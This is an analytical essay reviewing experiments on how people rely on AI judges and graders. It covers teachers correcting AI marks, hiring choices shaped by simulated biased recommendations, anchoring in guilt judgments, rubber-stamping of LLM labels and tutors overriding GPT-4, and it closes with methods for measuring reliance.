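The main result is that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.302 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' county, subject, age, education and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, or 14%. Random assignment should make the two groups similar without adjustment, so the direction of the effect is better established than its exact size.

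Even with the checklist, teachers corrected only a little over half of the three-point error when it came from a colleague and a little under half when it came from an AI. The experiment can't show how much of the remaining error was due to seeing the 5, because no group marked the work without seeing that score.

For lenient marks, the AI label made no significant difference. The researchers write that teachers "fully close the gap" in this scenario, but the average gaps of 1.8 and 1.9 show that they did not. The estimate of the label's effect is also so imprecise that its interval includes an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed significantly between the scenarios. Even so, there is much stronger evidence that the label matters for harsh marks than that it doesn't matter for lenient ones.

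The published analysis also differs from the registered plan in Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024), *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*. The public part of the plan describes 600 teachers and a comparison of how close their marks come to the first grader's, but doesn't mention harsh or lenient errors. The change of outcome matters little, because a teacher who stays closer to a harsh 5 usually ends up further from the fair 8. Splitting the results into harsh and lenient errors matters more, because the effect appeared in only one of the two scenarios. But that effect (p = 0.003) would still be significant after correcting for testing both.

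### Lower ratings but fewer corrections

After entering their mark, teachers rated the grader from −5 to +5 on ability, fairness, intent, responsibility and how well they could understand its reasoning. They rated the AI lower than the colleague in both scenarios, with the largest differences, about two points, in the lenient one. Teachers were also unenthusiastic about AI grading in general, with average ratings of 0.03 for whether AI can grade fairly, −1.03 for willingness to let it grade and −1.33 for whether this is ethically acceptable.

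Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they came from the AI than when they came from a colleague, though from these ratings alone one would probably predict the opposite. In Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), co-author Rigissa Megalokonomou says that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

This describes the two groups on average. Each teacher saw only one label, so the comparison doesn't show that the teachers who distrusted AI most corrected it least. The mismatch may also partly reflect the teachers' reasons for distrusting AI. Of the teachers who explained their reservations in comments, three out of four raised moral concerns, such as whether an AI would know that a pupil had been ill. A teacher can object to AI grading for that reason and still expect the AI to add up points correctly. But this can't fully explain the mismatch,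 because teachers also rated the AI's ability lower.

The effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The researchers advise caution about these differences because some of the confidence intervals overlap. Still, the results give a school no reason to assume that the teachers most confident with technology will be the best at catching an AI's mistakes.

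### Why did teachers correct harsh AI marks less?

The researchers tried to answer this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect passes through each rating:

indirect effect = effect of the AI label on the rating × link between the rating and the gap

For harsh marks, the indirect effect was 0.218 points through ability and 0.143 through responsibility, out of a total of 0.300. The researchers conclude that teachers left the harsh mark alone because they saw the AI as competent and accountable. They suggest that harshness itself may look like a sign of competence.

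The reported ratings don't fit this explanation well. If teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's, the first number in the product is negative, so the product can be positive only if the second number is negative too. That would mean that teachers who thought the grader more able corrected its mark *more*. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers write that the AI label raised perceived ability. The explanation depends on this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the lower ratings.

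The order of the questions is another problem, because teachers rated the grader after choosing their own mark. Someone who had left the 5 in place might have called the grader competent to justify that choice. The researchers used this order to keep the questions from influencing the marks, and they describe the mediation results as suggestive. The five ratings also rose and fell together, so they may largely reflect one general impression. This would explain why ability and responsibility appear to account for 73% and 48% of the effect, a total of more than 100%.

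The existing experiment shows that the label changed what teachers did, but it doesn't show why. In a stronger test, researchers would randomly tell some teachers that the grader had a good record and others that it had a poor one, then compare the teachers' corrections.

### Following recommendations that people called poor

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in hiring. The researchers gave 528 people four minutes to choose three of five job applicants to interview. One applicant was clearly unqualified. The other four were qualified and matched on quality. Two of them were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group.

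Participants first chose applicants without AI, then with simulated AI recommendations that showed varying degrees of racial bias. The most biased versions recommended both qualified applicants from one group and neither from the other. Participants had to leave out one of the four qualified applicants, so the AI's influence showed in whom they left out.

Without AI recommendations, participants chose both White applicants for high-status jobs about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended both, and fell to 9% when it recommended the other two applicants.

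Afterwards, participants rated the quality and importance of the recommendations. Those who rated the quality as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White applicants for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-White applicants. Among those who rated the recommendations as unimportant, choices shifted by an average of 4 points when the bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. Their rating therefore described their behaviour fairly well only when the bias matched the stereotypes.

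These comparisons were exploratory, and each participant gave one overall rating after seeing three sets of recommendations, only some of which were strongly biased. The applicants were also equally qualified, so someone could have a low opinion of the AI and still use it to break a tie. Breaking ties this way would be harmless in a single decision but would reproduce the AI's bias over hundreds.

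### Seeing the verdict before forming an opinion

People may also rely on a verdict without noticing, because it becomes the starting point for their own judgment. Psychologists call this anchoring. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether forming an opinion before seeing the AI's verdict helps.

In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw an assessment from a fictitious AI, which was right in the first two cases and contradicted the statements in the third. One group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, then gave their own judgment on a new screen. The other group did this in the opposite order. The table shows the results for the third case.

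| | AI's assessment first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment was correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Answer was correct when confirming or changing the AI's | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong assessment | 19.7% | 13.5% |

People judged much better before they saw the AI's wrong assessment, but those who judged first lost most of this advantage once they saw it. The 43.2% and 34.2% in the second row don't differ significantly. Only 10 of the 74 people who judged first agreed with the AI at the second step, while 32 were correct and the other 32 must have chosen "medium". A wrong verdict can therefore mislead people even when they reject it, because they may correct it only partly, as many of the Greek teachers did.

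The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first rated guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the AI's assessment first. Once both groups had seen the wrong assessments, their accuracy was again about equal.

Agudo and colleagues also asked participants in the first experiment how confident they were in the AI. They dropped the question from the second experiment because the answers had made no difference to the results.

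### Rubber-stamping

People who review an AI judge's work often see its label first, since confirming a label is quicker than writing one. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) call it the "rubber-stamp effect" when reviewers approve such labels without real scrutiny. They expect the effect to get worse as reviewers tire.

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay from Dietz's university, cites the experiments with criminal cases as evidence that this order usually leads to "blind agreement". That overstates the results. Only 25 of the 150 participants in the first experiment accepted the wrong assessment, so the experiments are better evidence of anchoring than of blind agreement.

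In annotation work, however, agreement can rise a lot. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched a language model's 43.9% of the time when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. The suggestions influenced the experts, but their labels didn't necessarily get worse, because some of the suggestions they adopted may have been right.

High agreement outside the laboratory is ambiguous for the same reason. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2% of the time with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials could have accepted predictions without checking them, the predictions could have been sound, or the officials could have lacked better information. To tell these apart, researchers need to know which predictions were wrong and whether the officials could have recognized the errors.

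### Tutors who overrode a judge that was right

People can also rely on an AI judge too little. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online decided whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Praise had to name the student's effort to count as effective, so "good job" alone was not enough. GPT-4 scored each piece of praise separately, as either effective or ineffective. The researchers selected the examples so that GPT-4 was right 80% of the time.

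Everyone judged some examples without AI and others with GPT-4's verdict, which appeared alone or with written reasons, highlighted text or both. The table compares errors without AI to errors with the verdict alone.

| Errors made by | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 right, verdict hidden | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4 right, verdict shown | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4 wrong, verdict hidden | 51.6% | 53.6% |
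| GPT-4 wrong, verdict shown | 66.0% | 75.5% |

Across the four versions with AI, tutors gave the wrong answer on 18% of the examples that GPT-4 had judged correctly, and non-tutors on 11%. (Chen and colleagues report averages of 19.5% and 13.1%, which include the version without AI.) Tutors were wrong on 70% of the examples that GPT-4 had judged incorrectly, and non-tutors on 80%.

GPT-4's verdicts influenced tutors less than non-tutors, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. A right verdict reduced tutors' errors by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for non-tutors, and a wrong one increased their errors by 14.4 points, compared with 21.9. Tutors were more sceptical of verdicts in general rather than better at spotting wrong ones. This lowered their accuracy because GPT-4 was usually right. When shown only the verdict, tutors were correct 70% of the time and non-tutors 74%, and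 both would have done better by accepting every verdict.

The tutors' scepticism would have limited the harm from a much worse judge. Compared with non-tutors, they gained 4.4 points less from each right verdict and lost 7.5 points less from each wrong one. If those rates held, a judge that was right less than about 63% of the time (7.5 / 11.9) would make both groups less accurate than they were without AI, but would harm the tutors less.

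The results don't show that expertise causes under-reliance. The tutors were 22 years old on average, 17 years younger than the non-tutors, and did no better than them without AI. Also, two senior tutors set the correct answers, with a learning scientist deciding when they disagreed, so overriding an AI verdict that was scored as correct may occasionally have been reasonable.

The Greek teachers seem to have had the opposite problem, but one experiment compared reliance on an AI with reliance on a colleague, while the other compared tutors with non-tutors. A professional could defer to an AI more than to a colleague and still defer to it less than a layperson would.

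### Measuring what people do with a verdict

A trust questionnaire alone can't show whether the judging format or the task changes how much people rely on an AI judge. People can give two AI judges the same rating but rely on them differently, or rate one lower but correct it less. Ratings are still useful for other questions, such as whether teachers would accept AI grading at their school. Researchers can measure reliance by recording several kinds of behaviour.

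| Measure | How to record it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections of planted errors | Insert verdicts known to be wrong and record whether, and how far, users change them | Users who expect traps may check more carefully than usual |
| Switching | Ask for an answer, show the verdict, then ask again | Switching is good when the verdict is right and bad when it is wrong |
| Checking | Record how long users spend and whether they open the original work | Users may spend the time on the explanation instead of the work |

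Dietz and colleagues recommend planting errors and rewarding reviewers who find them. If researchers flip a label but leave the judge's original reasons beside it, the test will often be too easy, because a reader could spot the contradiction without looking at the work. A realistic planted error needs reasons that support the wrong verdict. Researchers should also plant some right verdicts that look doubtful, or a user who rejects everything will seem vigilant.

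To measure whether people change their answer after seeing the AI's verdict, researchers have to ask for a first answer, and asking could itself change how people treat the verdict. The experiments with criminal cases suggest this may not be a serious problem. After seeing the AI's wrong assessment, people who had judged first and people who hadn't did not differ significantly in accuracy. Judging first could still have had a moderate effect, especially in the first experiment.

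Checking time is the weakest of these measures on its own. Tutors spent about 6 seconds on each example with GPT-4's verdict alone and 10 to 12 seconds with an explanation as well. Yet written explanations made participants more likely to follow wrong verdicts. Recording whether users opened the essay, and for how long, would be more informative than recording total time.

Comparing scoring with ranking also requires a measure that works for both. A user can partly correct a score of 5 by changing it to 6 or 7, but can only accept or reverse a verdict that A beats B. One solution is to use pairs of summaries where independent readers agree which is better. One group would see an AI give the worse summary a higher score, another would see an AI pick it as the winner, and both would then say which summary is better. A third group would answer without seeing a verdict, to show how often people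 choose the worse summary on their own. Repeating this with emails and policy answers would test the effect of the task.

The registered main outcomes of a planned trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), include both what teachers do with the AI's advice and how much they say they trust it. The trial will measure how often teachers adopt or override the advice and how this depends on its accuracy.

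### Why independent human labels have to come first

All of these measures require knowing which verdicts are right. If people write the reference labels after seeing the judge's verdicts, the judge will look more accurate than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled text for subjective tasks, some of them with a language model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. For some labels, a model's F1 score was as much as 0.56 higher when measured against these annotations than against annotations from people who worked without suggestions. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of correct cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

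A simple calculation shows how this could distort a comparison of two formats. Suppose a share p of a judge's verdicts is right, and reviewers accept all of those and a share w of the wrong ones. If their decisions become the reference labels, then

apparent accuracy = p + (1 − p) × w

When accuracy is measured by how often reviewers accept an AI judge's decisions, a judge with more persuasive mistakes appears more trustworthy. Suppose a scoring judge and a ranking judge are both right 70% of the time, and reviewers accept all their correct decisions. If reviewers also accept 20% of the scoring judge's mistakes and 80% of the ranking judge's, the measured accuracies are 76% and 94%. Users who are 94% confident in the ranking judge would look perfectly calibrated, although their confidence is 24 points too high.

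Independent labels are slow to collect, and people find it hard to reduce a long answer to one grade without help. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* instead proposes having experts list the facts a good answer should contain, then having a model look for them in each answer. The experts contribute their knowledge before the judge can influence them, but someone still has to check whether the model finds the facts reliably.

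People refine their criteria as they read more examples, so their first labels aren't always their best. Some EvalAssist users changed their expected answers after reading the judge's reasons, which could have been improvement or anchoring. Researchers can tell the difference by saving both answers and asking someone who hasn't seen the judge's verdict which one fits the criterion better.
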